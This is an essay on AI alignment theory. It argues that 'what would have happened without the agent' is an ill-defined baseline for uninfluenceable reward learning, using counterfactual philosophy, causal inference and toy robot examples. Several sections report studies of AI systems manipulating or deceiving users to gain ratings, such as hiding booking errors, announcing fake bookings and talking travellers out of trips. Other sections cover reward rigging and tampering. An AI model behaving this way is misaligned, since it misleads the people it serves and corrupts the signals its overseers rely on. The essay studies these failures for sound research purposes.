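# Why "what would have happened without the agent" is ill-defined as a baseline

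## Why a designer would refer to a world without the agent

In research on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, an *agent* is a system that chooses actions, and its *principal* is the person or body whose wishes it should serve. In several designs, the agent is meant to follow what its principal would have wanted, said or done without it. These designs use an imagined course of events, the *baseline*, either as a comparison for actual events or as a source of information about the principal's wishes. The words "without it" don't specify which baseline to use. A working agent always does something, so the designer has to choose a particular world to stand for "without it", and different choices can give the agent different goals.

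The designs respond to a problem about reward, the number that an agent's training or planning is meant to maximize. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward function as a rule that assigns a number to every complete history, which is the whole sequence of the agent's actions and observations. If the number tracks how satisfied the principal is, an agent can raise it either by doing what the principal wants or by changing what the principal wants (or says).

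Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced a small instance of the second way. They trained a chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error, and over training the model learned to leave it out. Sometimes it announced a booking that did not exist, sometimes it kept asking for details, and sometimes it cast doubt on the trip by asking, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" If the user dropped the trip, they would no longer need the ticket, and the assistant would avoid the bad rating.

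The experiment shows that this behaviour can arise without anyone intending it. The model had already gone through safety training and was almost entirely well behaved at the start, but a few rounds of optimising for ratings changed that. The experiment doesn't show how often deployed assistants behave this way, because the tool was designed to fail and another language model supplied the ratings.

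There is also some evidence from real use that approval is a poor measure of what people want. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that were not really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among the conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these outcomes got a thumbs-up more often than usual. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the assistant regretted it afterwards ("it wasn't me"). Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the ratings reflect a flaw in short-term approval as a training signal or a robust human desire to defer.

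The problem can arise without lying. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly but sincerely content. Asking her then whether the assistant served her well would not reveal the problem, because the assistant has influenced how she judges it.

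A formula shows where the gain comes from. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that says what an agent does in every situation it may meet; formally, it gives the probability of each action after each history. For an agent that learns its goal while acting on it, Armstrong and colleagues write the value of a policy as, in slightly simplified notation,

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi)\sum_{R}P(R\mid h)\,R(h).$$

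Here $h$ ranges over complete histories and $R$ over the reward functions the agent might learn. In the second sum, $h$ determines both how well events satisfied a given goal, through $R(h)$, and which goal the agent ends up with, through $P(R\mid h)$.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tool in the booking case works one time in ten and a discouraging remark changes the traveller's mind six times in ten. The agent gets a reward of 1 for meeting the traveller's latest stated wish and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is then 0.1 if it tries to book and 0.6 if it tries to talk the traveller out of the trip.

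The proposed remedy removes the agent's influence from $P(R\mid h)$ by defining the goal as whatever the traveller would have asked for without the agent. If that is the flight, it remains the flight whatever the agent says, so trying to book is still worth 0.1 and the discouraging remark is now worth nothing. The agent can still change the traveller's mind, but it gains no reward by doing so, because the remark does not alter what the traveller would have requested in a world without the agent. The actual conversation matters only as evidence of that request. Armstrong and colleagues show that a designer can make any goal-learning process "uninfluenceable" in this way, meaning that it depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change.

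One objection is that people often want an AI system to influence them. As Carroll and colleagues point out, influence may be the whole value of a tutor or a therapy chatbot, and an agent that takes its goal from how the principal would have developed without it gives up the chance to improve on that development. A designer who fears manipulation more than missed improvement might accept this loss. The other difficulty is that somebody has to specify what the world without the agent is.

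### Candidates for "without the agent"

The obvious candidate is a world in which the agent does nothing. Many formal models include a *null action*, which is one of the agent's available actions, labelled "do nothing". Armstrong and colleagues use one in a chess example. A coin toss decides whether the agent is rewarded for a win by white or by black, and before the toss the agent may either reverse that assignment or take the null action. The label is accurate in this example because the rules specify that the null action leaves the assignment unchanged.

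Outside a toy example, the label may be inaccurate. If the assistant stays silent, the traveller may conclude that the site is down and give up on the trip. If it delays for ten minutes, someone else may buy the last cheap seat. If it refuses, she will think that somebody considers the request unwise or that the system is broken, and either belief can change what she asks for next.

Philosophers of causation disagree about whether an omission is a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the case of a gardener who fails to water a plant. If causes are defined by what would change under manipulation, the failure causes the plant's death, because changing whether the gardener waters would change whether the plant dies. If a physical process carrying energy or momentum must run from cause to effect, the failure causes nothing. A designer does not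 have to settle this, because the plant's fate depends on the watering under either theory. Outcomes can depend on an agent's silence in the same way, so a world in which the agent stays silent is a poor substitute for a world without the agent.

A *default policy* is the policy a designer chooses to stand in for "without the agent". It covers every situation, whereas the null action is a single move, and it need not be inaction. In a simulated recommender system, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses a default policy that picks articles at random and computes what users' preferences would have been under it. Random selection is not neutral either, since users' preferences in that simulation drifted somewhat even when the articles were random.

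Two further candidate baselines remove the agent altogether. In the *never-switched-on* baseline, the agent exists but nobody started it. The traveller sees a notice that the assistant is unavailable and rings the airline, and an engineer wonders what went wrong. In the *never-built* baseline, nobody made the agent. The company might then have kept its human booking clerks, and one of them might have mentioned the storm forecast. The traveller might also have decided on her own to stay at home.

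The last candidate, the *held-fixed* baseline, is the actual world with the agent still running, except that one or more variables, such as a user's opinions, take a chosen value whatever the agent does. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes a system that selects posts for a user and earns reward for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's *original* opinions. The system therefore cannot increase its reward by changing the user's mind. For the traveller, the designer would hold fixed the wish she first typed, even though it doesn't mention a storm she had not yet heard of.

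These baselines are easy to confuse. Carroll and colleagues write that to call a person influenced one must answer the question "relative to what?", and they answer it by referring to how the person's reward function would have evolved in the absence of the system. Later they propose that an agent's policy must be at least as good as the system not existing, according to every reward function the person could come to have. In both places the prose describes a world where the system was never built, but the mathematics uses an inaction policy, under which the agent takes a "no-operation" action at every step. They acknowledge that such a policy is hard to ground in practice, but argue that it still helps with theoretical analysis, and that designers have even more reason to be cautious about influence where nobody can say what inaction would be. That seems right for theory, but a designer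 who has to compute a reward still needs to choose a baseline.

### Reading a barometer and setting one

Even with a candidate chosen, a supposition such as "if the agent had been silent" can mean two things. The standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes from Jeffrey (1969), is a barometer. Low air pressure makes the barometer fall and also brings storms, but the barometer has no effect on the weather.

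*Conditioning* on a low barometer reading means keeping only the days when the reading was low. Pressure was low on many of those days, so storms are common among them. *Intervening* means pushing the needle down by hand without changing the causes that normally move it, so storms are no more frequent than usual.

To see the size of the gap, borrow the figures that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* uses for a case with the same structure. Let pressure be low on 20% of days. On those days a low reading has probability 0.9, and so does a storm; on all other days each has probability 0.1. Low readings then occur on 26% of days, and about 69% of the days with a low reading have low pressure. This gives

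$$P(\text{storm}\mid\text{low reading})\approx 0.69\times 0.9+0.31\times 0.1\approx 0.65,$$

$$P(\text{storm}\mid do(\text{low reading}))=0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.1=0.26.$$

The *do* is computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. The intervention sets the reading to a constant, replacing the rule that made it depend on pressure, and leaves every other rule in the model unchanged.

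The difference can reverse a decision. In the original case, a hidden potassium deficiency makes a woman, Cheryl, more likely both to eat bananas and to get migraines, but the bananas do no harm. She values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20. If she calculates expected value by conditioning on her choice, eating a banana has a value of about −12 and abstaining −2.4, so she should abstain. If she treats her choice as an intervention, the values are −4.2 and −5.2, so she should eat it.

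A supposition handled by conditioning is an *evidential counterfactual*, and one handled by intervention is a *causal counterfactual*. The two can give very different answers for the booking assistant too. Suppose the assistant falls silent mainly when its servers are overloaded, which tends to happen when a storm grounds flights and thousands of people write in at once. Conditioning on silence then selects cases in which most travellers want refunds. But if someone silences the assistant by hand on a calm day, this traveller still wants to go to New York. An agent that took its goal from conditioning would start cancelling tickets. The two calculations agree if nothing that affects the silence also affects what travellers want, for example if a lottery decides when the assistant goes silent.

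Estimating what a principal *would have* said also uses evidence from what actually happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient who failed to recover and may or may not have taken a certain drug. To judge whether she would have recovered with the drug, we should first infer her condition from what is known about her, and then imagine the treatment. Using the recovery rate among treated patients would be wrong, because her failure to recover makes it more likely that, for example, her immune system is weak. A causal counterfactual about the traveller should likewise draw on everything the real conversation revealed about her before setting the assistant to silent.

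### Four questions for each design

A specification that refers to a world without the agent is therefore incomplete until it answers four questions.

1. **What replaces the agent?** It may be a null action, some other default policy, a machine nobody switched on, a machine nobody built, or a variable held at a chosen value.

2. **From what moment?** Removing an assistant from today onwards leaves in place everything it has already done to its user. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) treats the alternatives as separate estimation problems. Predicting a user's future preferences from past interactions is one task. Working out what they would have been had a different policy run from the very first interaction is another, and it means using a record made under the actual policy to infer what the user was like before it began.

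3. **By which kind of counterfactual?** The designer may condition on the agent's absence or intervene to bring it about. The choice matters whenever the absence has causes that also bear on what the principal wants, and it will matter again for agents with a shutdown button.

4. **Whose wishes result?** The baseline may contain a traveller who spoke to a clerk, or one who gave up on a dead website, and the agent will serve that traveller. It may even contain a different adviser. In an experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, a simulated robot can ask either of two parents which career to pursue, and the default policy sends it to the mother, so her answer is the one that counts.

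## An instruction in an envelope: several ways to remove the agent

To show how a goal can be beyond an agent's influence, Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling a new agent to maximise the reward function in a certain envelope. The instruction could refer to the function that was there an hour ago, the one that will be there in an hour, or the one that would have been there in an hour "if we had not turned you on".

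Suppose an operator, Ruth, is deciding between two jobs for the agent. Watering the office plants is easy and would earn it a reward of 10, while cataloguing a damaged archive is hard and would earn it 1. The agent thinks she is equally likely to choose either. If it must follow whatever message is in the envelope in an hour, its expected reward for leaving the envelope alone is $0.5\times 10+0.5\times 1=5.5$. It would get 10 by slipping in its own note about the plants or by talking Ruth into writing one. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*, meaning that the agent's actions can shift, on average, which goal it learns.

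An instruction that refers to what the envelope held an hour ago removes the temptation to tamper, because nothing the agent does now can change that. If the note has since gone missing, the agent has to work out what was on it, and tampering only destroys evidence. The drawback is that Ruth can't use the coming hour to think. Armstrong and colleagues accept that this drawback is general, because a goal that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable goal must therefore settle a great deal in advance.

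The counterfactual wording seems to avoid that drawback. Ruth has her hour in the imagined world. The agent gains nothing by forging a note in the actual world, because its note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been in the envelope. Armstrong and colleagues therefore count this goal as uninfluenceable too. But their mathematical version of the thought experiment replaces "if we had not turned you on" with a policy that the agent might have followed, and the construction works for any policy, so the proof that the agent can't tamper doesn't help a designer decide what the envelope would have held.

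### Ruth's office at ten o'clock

It is nine in the morning, Ruth has just started the agent, and she means to have a message in the envelope by ten.

If the agent runs but stays idle, she sees a lit screen and no activity. After twenty minutes she restarts the program, and at ten the envelope holds a repair order: run the diagnostics, then ring the supplier. The real agent, which works perfectly well, would then have the goal of getting itself repaired. (If someone had told Ruth that the agent was idle on purpose, she would have written about plants or the archive as planned, so even this baseline can produce two different messages.)

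If the machine is switched off, she may have no reason to write to it. The envelope could well be empty at ten, or hold a note asking a colleague to water the plants. Its contents depend on why the machine is off. If it failed to start, she would probably try again, but if she had decided that the agent was dangerous, she would be unlikely to leave it instructions.

If nobody had built the agent, the differences would begin months or years earlier. The company might have bought a rival system and hired Tom, who knows how to run it, instead of Ruth. In his message, Tom would tell that system to draft invoices. Or the room might contain a filing clerk and no envelope, because the company introduced the envelope only for the agent.

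A designer could also leave the agent running and hold Ruth's state of mind fixed. If all her beliefs and wishes stay as they were at nine, she writes at ten what she would have written at nine, and the hour of reflection is lost again. The designer could instead fix less, such as only her belief that the agent is running normally, and let the rest of her thinking continue. She would then finish weighing the plants against the archive and write down her choice. Most people probably picture this when they first hear the instruction, even though the agent has still been turned on.

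All these goals are uninfluenceable, so protection against tampering is no reason to prefer one to another.

### Ambiguity, presupposition and authorship

This baseline has three separate faults, and fixing one can leave the others in place. The most obvious is ambiguity, since several possible worlds fit the phrase "what would have happened without the agent". A designer can reduce the ambiguity by adding detail, for example that a fuse blew at nine o'clock and Ruth knew the replacement would take a week.

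In that world the envelope may still be empty, however much detail we add about the fuse. The problem is one of *presupposition*, meaning what a sentence takes for granted. An order to water the plants presupposes that there is somebody to carry it out. Similarly, a phrase about the message that would have been in the envelope presupposes that there would have been one. If the envelope is empty, the phrase gives the agent no goal.

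People often repair such failures in conversation without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes a family of theories on which "if A had been the case" presupposes that A is compatible with the background facts the speakers are assuming. When it isn't, the speakers *accommodate* it by widening the range of worlds under consideration until A is true in some of them. Anyone who hears "if we had not turned you on" immediately considers worlds where the machine is off. But for the envelope to contain a message, the listener also has to favour worlds where Ruth writes one anyway, perhaps because she plans to start the machine later. It is an open problem for these theories which worlds accommodation should add.

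A designer has to specify the repair explicitly. Armstrong and colleagues met a mild form of the problem with their simulated robot and its two parents. The robot can finish without asking either parent, so the researchers had to stipulate what it has learned in that case. They chose even odds between the two careers, banker and doctor.

If the agent had never been built, the envelope may still contain a clear message, but Tom would have written it. The instruction mentions an envelope but doesn't specify who writes the message. Adding Ruth's name helps, but the designer must then explain why she is in the room, since without the agent she would have taken a job elsewhere. After two years in that job, she might also want different things. Whether she would still be the principal depends on whose wishes ought to count, and describing the imagined world in more detail doesn't settle that.

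### Letting context choose the world

On the best-known theory of counterfactuals, associated with the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, this ambiguity is normal. The theory holds that "if A had been so, C would have been so" is true, roughly, when C holds in all the closest possible worlds in which A holds. Lewis measured closeness by similarity to the actual world, and which similarities matter depends on the conversation. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) recalls the question of whether Caesar, if he had been in command in Korea, would have used the atom bomb or catapults. Either answer is right in a suitable context, but nobody may give both at once.

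Lewis narrows the options. We ordinarily assume that if the present were different, the past would have been the same. In an example he borrows from another philosopher, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, so if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls the second argument *back-tracking* and regards it as correct only in special contexts.

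Both kinds of argument apply to Ruth. The back-tracking argument is that she never leaves a machine off unless it is defective, so if this one had been off, she must have found a defect, and the envelope would hold a complaint to the manufacturer. On the standard reading, her morning is unchanged until shortly before nine, and then the machine somehow doesn't start.

How it doesn't start is unspecified. Lewis allows a short transition period before the supposed event, to join the imagined world smoothly to the actual past. For example, a match a foot from the box needs time to get there before anyone can strike it. He accepts that the transition may be able to go several ways, and that there is perhaps no truth about the details. These details hardly matter for a match, but Ruth's transition may include her reason for leaving the switch alone, which affects what she writes.

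The choice of similarities can even bring the tampering back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis first proposed using our everyday sense of overall similarity. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that if President Nixon had pressed a button to launch nuclear missiles, there would have been a nuclear war, even though a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles looks far more like our own. Lewis answered with a ranking in which approximate resemblance in matters of fact counts for little or nothing.

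If the agent forges a note about the plants, then on the everyday measure, the most similar world without the agent could be one where Ruth happens to write the same words, because those words are in the actual envelope. The forgery would then have changed what she "would have written". Lewis's later ranking largely prevents this because it gives very little weight to that kind of resemblance.

Leaving the choice to context carries another danger. Lewis remarks that when someone offers a back-tracking argument, cooperative listeners switch to a reading that gives the speaker a chance to be right. An agent could shift its operators' reading in the same way by discussing with them what they would have written. If their reading determines its reward, the agent's goal again depends on what the agent does.

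### Naming a variable, or saying how it changed

Judea Pearl's interventions depend less on conversational context, because the modeller has to name a variable and the value it takes. In a model of the office, $do(\text{switch}=\text{off})$ cuts the link between Ruth's judgment and the switch, so the switch being off isn't evidence that she had a reason for leaving the machine off. She finds it off, and the rest of the model determines what she writes.

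However, the agent's absence could correspond to several variables in that model. Under the earlier assumptions about the office, $do(\text{output}=\text{none})$ gives the repair order, $do(\text{switch}=\text{off})$ gives the empty envelope, and $do(\text{built}=\text{no})$ gives Tom's invoices. Setting Ruth's belief to "running normally" gives the plants or the archive. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, writes that partly specified actions, such as painting a wall red or blue, produce a range of values unless one adds further assumptions. "Without the agent", taken literally, likewise gives a set of messages.

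Pearl was arguing against epidemiologists who think that naming a variable is often not enough to specify an intervention. Hernán and Taubman (2008) argued in *Does obesity shorten life?* that studies of obesity and mortality don't specify which interventions on body mass index (weight relative to height) they are comparing. Different ways of changing a person's index may affect mortality differently, even if they bring it to the same value.

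The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, illustrates this with a man called Zeus who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. In one universe he gains it by exercising less, and a heart attack kills him at 49. In a second universe, identical until his 35th birthday, he gains it by eating more and has no fatal heart attack before 50. "Zeus gains 20 kilograms" is therefore too vague to determine whether he has a fatal heart attack before 50.

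An office without its agent can take several forms, because something else will fill the gap. *Causal Inference* similarly recommends that researchers studying exercise specify how people would otherwise spend the time, for instance rehearsing with a band or watching television. By contrast, *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, a 2026 study of organ transplants, assumes that survival without a transplant has a single version because "non-treatment" doesn't vary, while survival after one has several because donated livers vary in quality.

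When there are several versions, one option is to average over them. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write $Y_j(a,k)$ for the outcome of person $j$ under treatment $a$ in version $k$, where the versions might be different surgeons. A patient who can't choose her surgeon may want exactly the average over surgeons, although that average holds only for the current way of assigning them. A designer could similarly weight each kind of absence by how often it occurs. The mathematics of Armstrong and colleagues allows this, since one can average the numbers that different reward functions assign. But the patient wants to know her chances, whereas Ruth wants a particular job done, and averaging could produce a goal weighted three-quarters toward the repair order and one-quarter toward invoices, which nobody in any of the imagined worlds asked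 for.

Pearl rejects the demand to say how a variable came to have its value. On his account, the effect of obesity doesn't depend on diet or exercise. His *do* operator stands for a minimal, imaginary intervention, as if nature increased the fat in a muscle and left everything else alone. He adds that blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ by Hernán and Taubman's criterion. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016), similarly complain that conditions such as hypertension could no longer count as causes, which would break with their field's successful past practice.

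These are good arguments about medical conditions, and they help a little with the envelope, because given $do(\text{switch}=\text{off})$, nobody has to say whether a fuse or a finger was responsible. But they don't give the designer a reason to choose the switch. Pearl himself grants that body mass index is a coarse proxy and that a proper description of obesity would list many factors. An agent's absence also involves many factors, including its output, its power supply and Ruth's beliefs about it, and somebody has to decide which of them change.

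Armstrong and colleagues' wording is more precise than a bare "without you", because turning a machine on is a human action at a known time, like taking a pill. VanderWeele (2018), in the eAppendix for *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, notes that we can easily imagine a patient taking pill A instead of pill B while the rest of the universe stays the same. It is harder to imagine only a town's temperature being different, since the wind, the air pressure and the weather in neighbouring towns might also have to differ. But VanderWeele warns that even a human action can be ambiguous if it matters, for example, whether the patient takes the pill in the morning or the evening.

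### Where the versions agree

Nobody can describe an imagined world completely, and often nobody needs to. VanderWeele calls a supposition well defined for a given outcome if, for each person, every way of filling in the details leads to the same result, or to the same probabilities of each result. In the notation for versions of treatment, the condition is

$$Y_j(a,k)=Y_j(a,k')\quad\text{for every person } j \text{ and all versions } k,k'.$$

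*Causal Inference* gives the example of running round a park. A study of exercise needn't specify whether people run clockwise or anticlockwise, because experts agree that the direction makes no difference to health.

Whether the condition holds depends on the outcome. How a person became obese may matter a great deal for heart disease but not at all for whether an employer who sees their photograph invites them to an interview. The condition is also easier to meet when the outcome is coarser. Two versions of a treatment may produce slightly different blood pressures, but if both are below 130, the versions agree on whether blood pressure is below that threshold.

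The vagueness of the instruction in the envelope is harmless under the same condition. Suppose head office posts a list of chores to every branch each morning, whether or not the branch has a machine. The list is the same whether this branch's agent is idle, switched off or never built. The counterfactual wording is still useful, because an agent told to follow whatever list arrives could intercept the original and substitute an easier one.

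Armstrong and colleagues include a comparable case in which the simulated robot's two parents are certain to agree, so it doesn't matter which of them the default policy consults. If the robot also thinks "banker" and "doctor" equally likely, the ordinary learner and the counterfactual learner both ask the father, who is nearer, and act on his answer. Coarser questions can also have answers that don't depend on the baseline. Ruth's choice between the plants and the archive may vary, but there is presumably no baseline in which she would have told the agent to burn the archive.

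So the versions agree when nothing that differs between them affects the message, or when the effect is too small to alter the answer the agent needs. A designer can't be sure of this by inspection. *Causal Inference* asks how we know that no important vagueness remains, and answers, "We don't." Experts judge from current knowledge, and later research could show, for example, that leaning to one side while running is harmful.

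The book also describes two hypothetical surgical trials with the same protocol, which doesn't specify how to match patients with surgeons. In one, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the other, the matching ignores risk and experience, and many high-risk patients die. For an agent, the unspecified detail most likely to change the outcome is whether the person writing the message knows that the machine is there and expects it to work. Head office can post its chores without knowing this, but Ruth can't decide what to ask of the machine in front of her without knowing it.

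## Two toy robots: the default policy decides who is obeyed

Much of the trouble with Ruth's envelope came from facts about her office that nobody had written down. In a toy world the designer specifies every fact, so anyone can calculate exactly what a given stand-in for "without the agent" implies. This section works through two robots from the literature, each of which takes its goal from what would have happened under a default policy. Both robots stop manipulating their goals, as their designers intended, but changing the default policy changes what they do and whom they serve.

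### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues explain these terms with the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal that parent names. The banking goal is easier to satisfy, with a reward of 10 compared with 1 for medicine.

A *learning process* $\rho$ is a rule that assigns a probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ to each reward function $R$, given a complete history $h$. For the child, if the chosen parent said "banker", the banker function gets probability 1, and likewise for "doctor". The child also has beliefs about its *environment* $\mu$, which determines what each parent would say. There are four possible environments because each of the two parents has two possible answers.

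Suppose the child is certain that its mother would say banker and its father doctor. It can't learn anything by asking, so in effect it chooses a career by choosing a parent, and to maximise reward it goes to the mother. To describe this formally, Armstrong and colleagues average the reward functions that a history could lead to:

$$e(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R.$$

The average is itself a reward function, since a reward function only assigns numbers to histories. The process is *unriggable* if the expected value of this average, $\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi)\,e(h)$, is the same for every policy $\pi$, starting from any partial history $h_m$. Otherwise it is riggable. This child's process is riggable, because asking the mother yields the banker function and asking the father yields the doctor function.

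The online post *rigging is a form of wireheading* has a more everyday example (wireheading means an agent takes control of its own reward signal). A bot guards the private part of a forum and earns reward for admitting people who are allowed in. It checks this by asking for a password, so it can earn more by telling people the password.

A riggable process can also make an agent accept a loss that no goal justifies. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career follows, the child still asks her, because $10-1=9$ is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Yet asking her is now worse by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads an optimal agent to accept such a loss, and that every riggable process would lead one to accept it after some relabelling of its reward functions.

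But an agent can still influence an unriggable process. If all four environments are equally likely, each parent says banker half the time, so the choice of parent doesn't shift the average. When the parents disagree, though, that choice decides the career. Similarly, the chess-playing agent from earlier could reverse the coin toss that sets its goal. Reversing a fair toss leaves the odds even, so the process is unriggable. But reversing it also means the agent is rewarded when its own side loses, and since losing on purpose is much easier than winning, the agent always reverses the toss.

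An *uninfluenceable* process rules this out. There must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns goals to environments, such that

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The history matters here only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. The child with four equally likely environments fails this test. Once it hears its mother say "banker", banking is certain, so $\eta$ would have to assign banking to every environment where she says that. Likewise, $\eta$ would have to assign medicine to every environment where its father says "doctor". These requirements conflict in the environment where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". If the parents always agree, there is no conflict and the process is uninfluenceable.

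Reward learning for chat models can be riggable too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's own answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the chat model then trains on that reward. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built a chat model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". When two answers were otherwise similar, their judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without the word 79% of the time. But it also preferred better answers, so the reward model came to favour the word in 77% of test pairs. Further training raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. Human raters produced a similar skew in the comparisons.

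The experiment is a clear case of a learned reward that depends on the policy that supplied the evidence, even though the chat model didn't plan any of this and the researchers created the link between quality and the word themselves.

### Reading the goal from a default policy

To make any learning process uninfluenceable, Armstrong and colleagues choose a default policy $\pi$ and define

$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho).$$

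For each possible environment, the calculation applies the original learning rule $\rho$ to the histories that the default policy would produce there. The resulting probabilities for goals depend only on the environment. If the default is to ask the mother, the child's goal is whatever she would answer, even if the child never speaks to her.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a closely related idea, called a counterfactual reward function. In its example, a robot pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Because of an error, the robot's program rewards it for bringing rocks instead of diamonds to the goal area. If the robot visits the user's square, the user corrects the program. The robot can also step on two other squares that change the program directly. An ordinary learner changes the program to reward both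 rocks and diamonds, then collects them all.

The counterfactual version uses a fixed policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, under which the robot goes to the user and stays there. The robot predicts that under this policy the user would have corrected the program, so it collects diamonds, as the user wants. Everitt and colleagues point out that this approach has a practical advantage over having an agent infer people's true wishes directly, which requires the designer to specify how people's statements relate to those wishes. A counterfactual agent can instead learn from experience how the user updates the program, provided the user would behave the same way in the imagined world.

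They describe $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ as a policy with minimal influence on the reward function. But in this example, walking to the user changes the reward function, and standing still doesn't. If we took "minimal influence" literally and had $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ stand still, the robot would still wrongly collect rocks. The policy that gives the right answer involves the user by walking to them.

### A robot with two parents

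In their experiment, Armstrong and colleagues replace the child with a robot on a grid four squares wide and three high. It starts in the middle row, with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. There is money directly to the north and a stethoscope directly to the south. The banker function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for every move. The first parent the robot reaches tells it which function is correct. An episode ends when the robot reaches the money or the stethoscope, or walks into a wall.

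The paper compares two robots. The *standard* robot takes its goal from whichever parent it reaches first. The *counterfactual* robot's goal is whatever the mother would say if it followed its default policy, "east, east, east", which takes it to her and then into the wall.

Both robots use Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action in each situation will eventually bring. There are 36 situations, because the robot can be in any of 12 squares and can believe in the banker function, the doctor function or an even mixture of the two. Armstrong and colleagues ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up, with an exploration rate of 0.1 and at most ten moves per episode.

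In one setup, the mother always says banker and the father always says doctor. The counterfactual robot learns to go straight to the money, for $10-0.1=9.9$. The standard robot also goes to the money, but first it walks to the mother and back. It can predict her answer perfectly, but its learning rule counts only answers it has heard. The trip takes five moves instead of one, so the robot gets 9.5.

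When both parents would say doctor, the standard robot avoids asking. Until it hears from a parent, its goal is an even mixture of the two functions, and the money is worth 5 on that mixture. So it goes straight north and scores 4.9 on the mixture, but −0.1 on the goal both parents would have given it. The counterfactual robot fetches the stethoscope and gets 0.9. This is the most persuasive result in the paper, because the parents agree and nobody has to decide which is right.

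In the last comparison, all four environments are equally likely. The standard robot asks the father, who is nearer, and has an expected score of 5.2. The counterfactual robot goes farther to ask the mother and gets 5.0. Armstrong and colleagues then score the standard robot by the mother's answer, and its average falls to 2.45. This is because the parents disagree half the time, and in those cases the robot pursues the father's choice and gets only the penalty for its three moves, −0.3.

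That figure depends on treating the mother as the authority. Armstrong and colleagues state explicitly that they take the counterfactual process as the correct one. If we score both robots by the father's answer instead, the standard robot still scores 5.2 and the counterfactual robot falls to 2.25.

### Other defaults for the same family

Armstrong and colleagues tested only the default policy of walking to the mother. The other rows of this table are new calculations, made by putting different default policies into their formula. In every row, the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, and the robot knows this.

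| Default policy | Goal | What the robot does | Expected reward by that goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, east, east (reaches the mother) | Banker | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| West, west (reaches the father) | Doctor | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| East, north, north (reaches neither) | Even mixture | Takes the money | 4.9 |
| A random direction at every move | About 41% banker, 59% doctor | Takes the money | About 4.0 |

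All four goals are uninfluenceable, so that property doesn't favour any of them. The size of the reward doesn't either, because each row measures success by a different goal. A robot that follows the father hasn't done worse than one that follows the mother merely because the reward for medicine is smaller.

The third default leaves both parents out, but it isn't neutral, because this robot has no null action. It can only move north, south, east or west, and on its first move three of those directions lead to the father, the money or the stethoscope. To avoid all of these and the mother, it has to walk a particular route into a wall.

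Adding a "stay put" action wouldn't make the default neutral. The robot would stand still for ten moves without asking anyone, and its goal would again be the stipulated even mixture. That mixture favours the money because, with rewards of 10 and 1, the robot goes north whenever the banker function has a probability above 1/11.

This matters most in the family where both parents would say doctor. With "stay put" as the default, the counterfactual robot's goal is still the even mixture, so it takes the money without asking anyone. When the standard robot did this in the experiment, it counted as a failure. For the counterfactual robot, the same behaviour is correct by definition, although both parents object to it.

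If the robot picks each direction at random, the father has about three times as much influence as the mother because he happens to stand one square closer. The robot reaches him first about 27% of the time and her first about 9% of the time. In the remaining 64% or so, the episode ends before it reaches either parent.

### The same default in two different families

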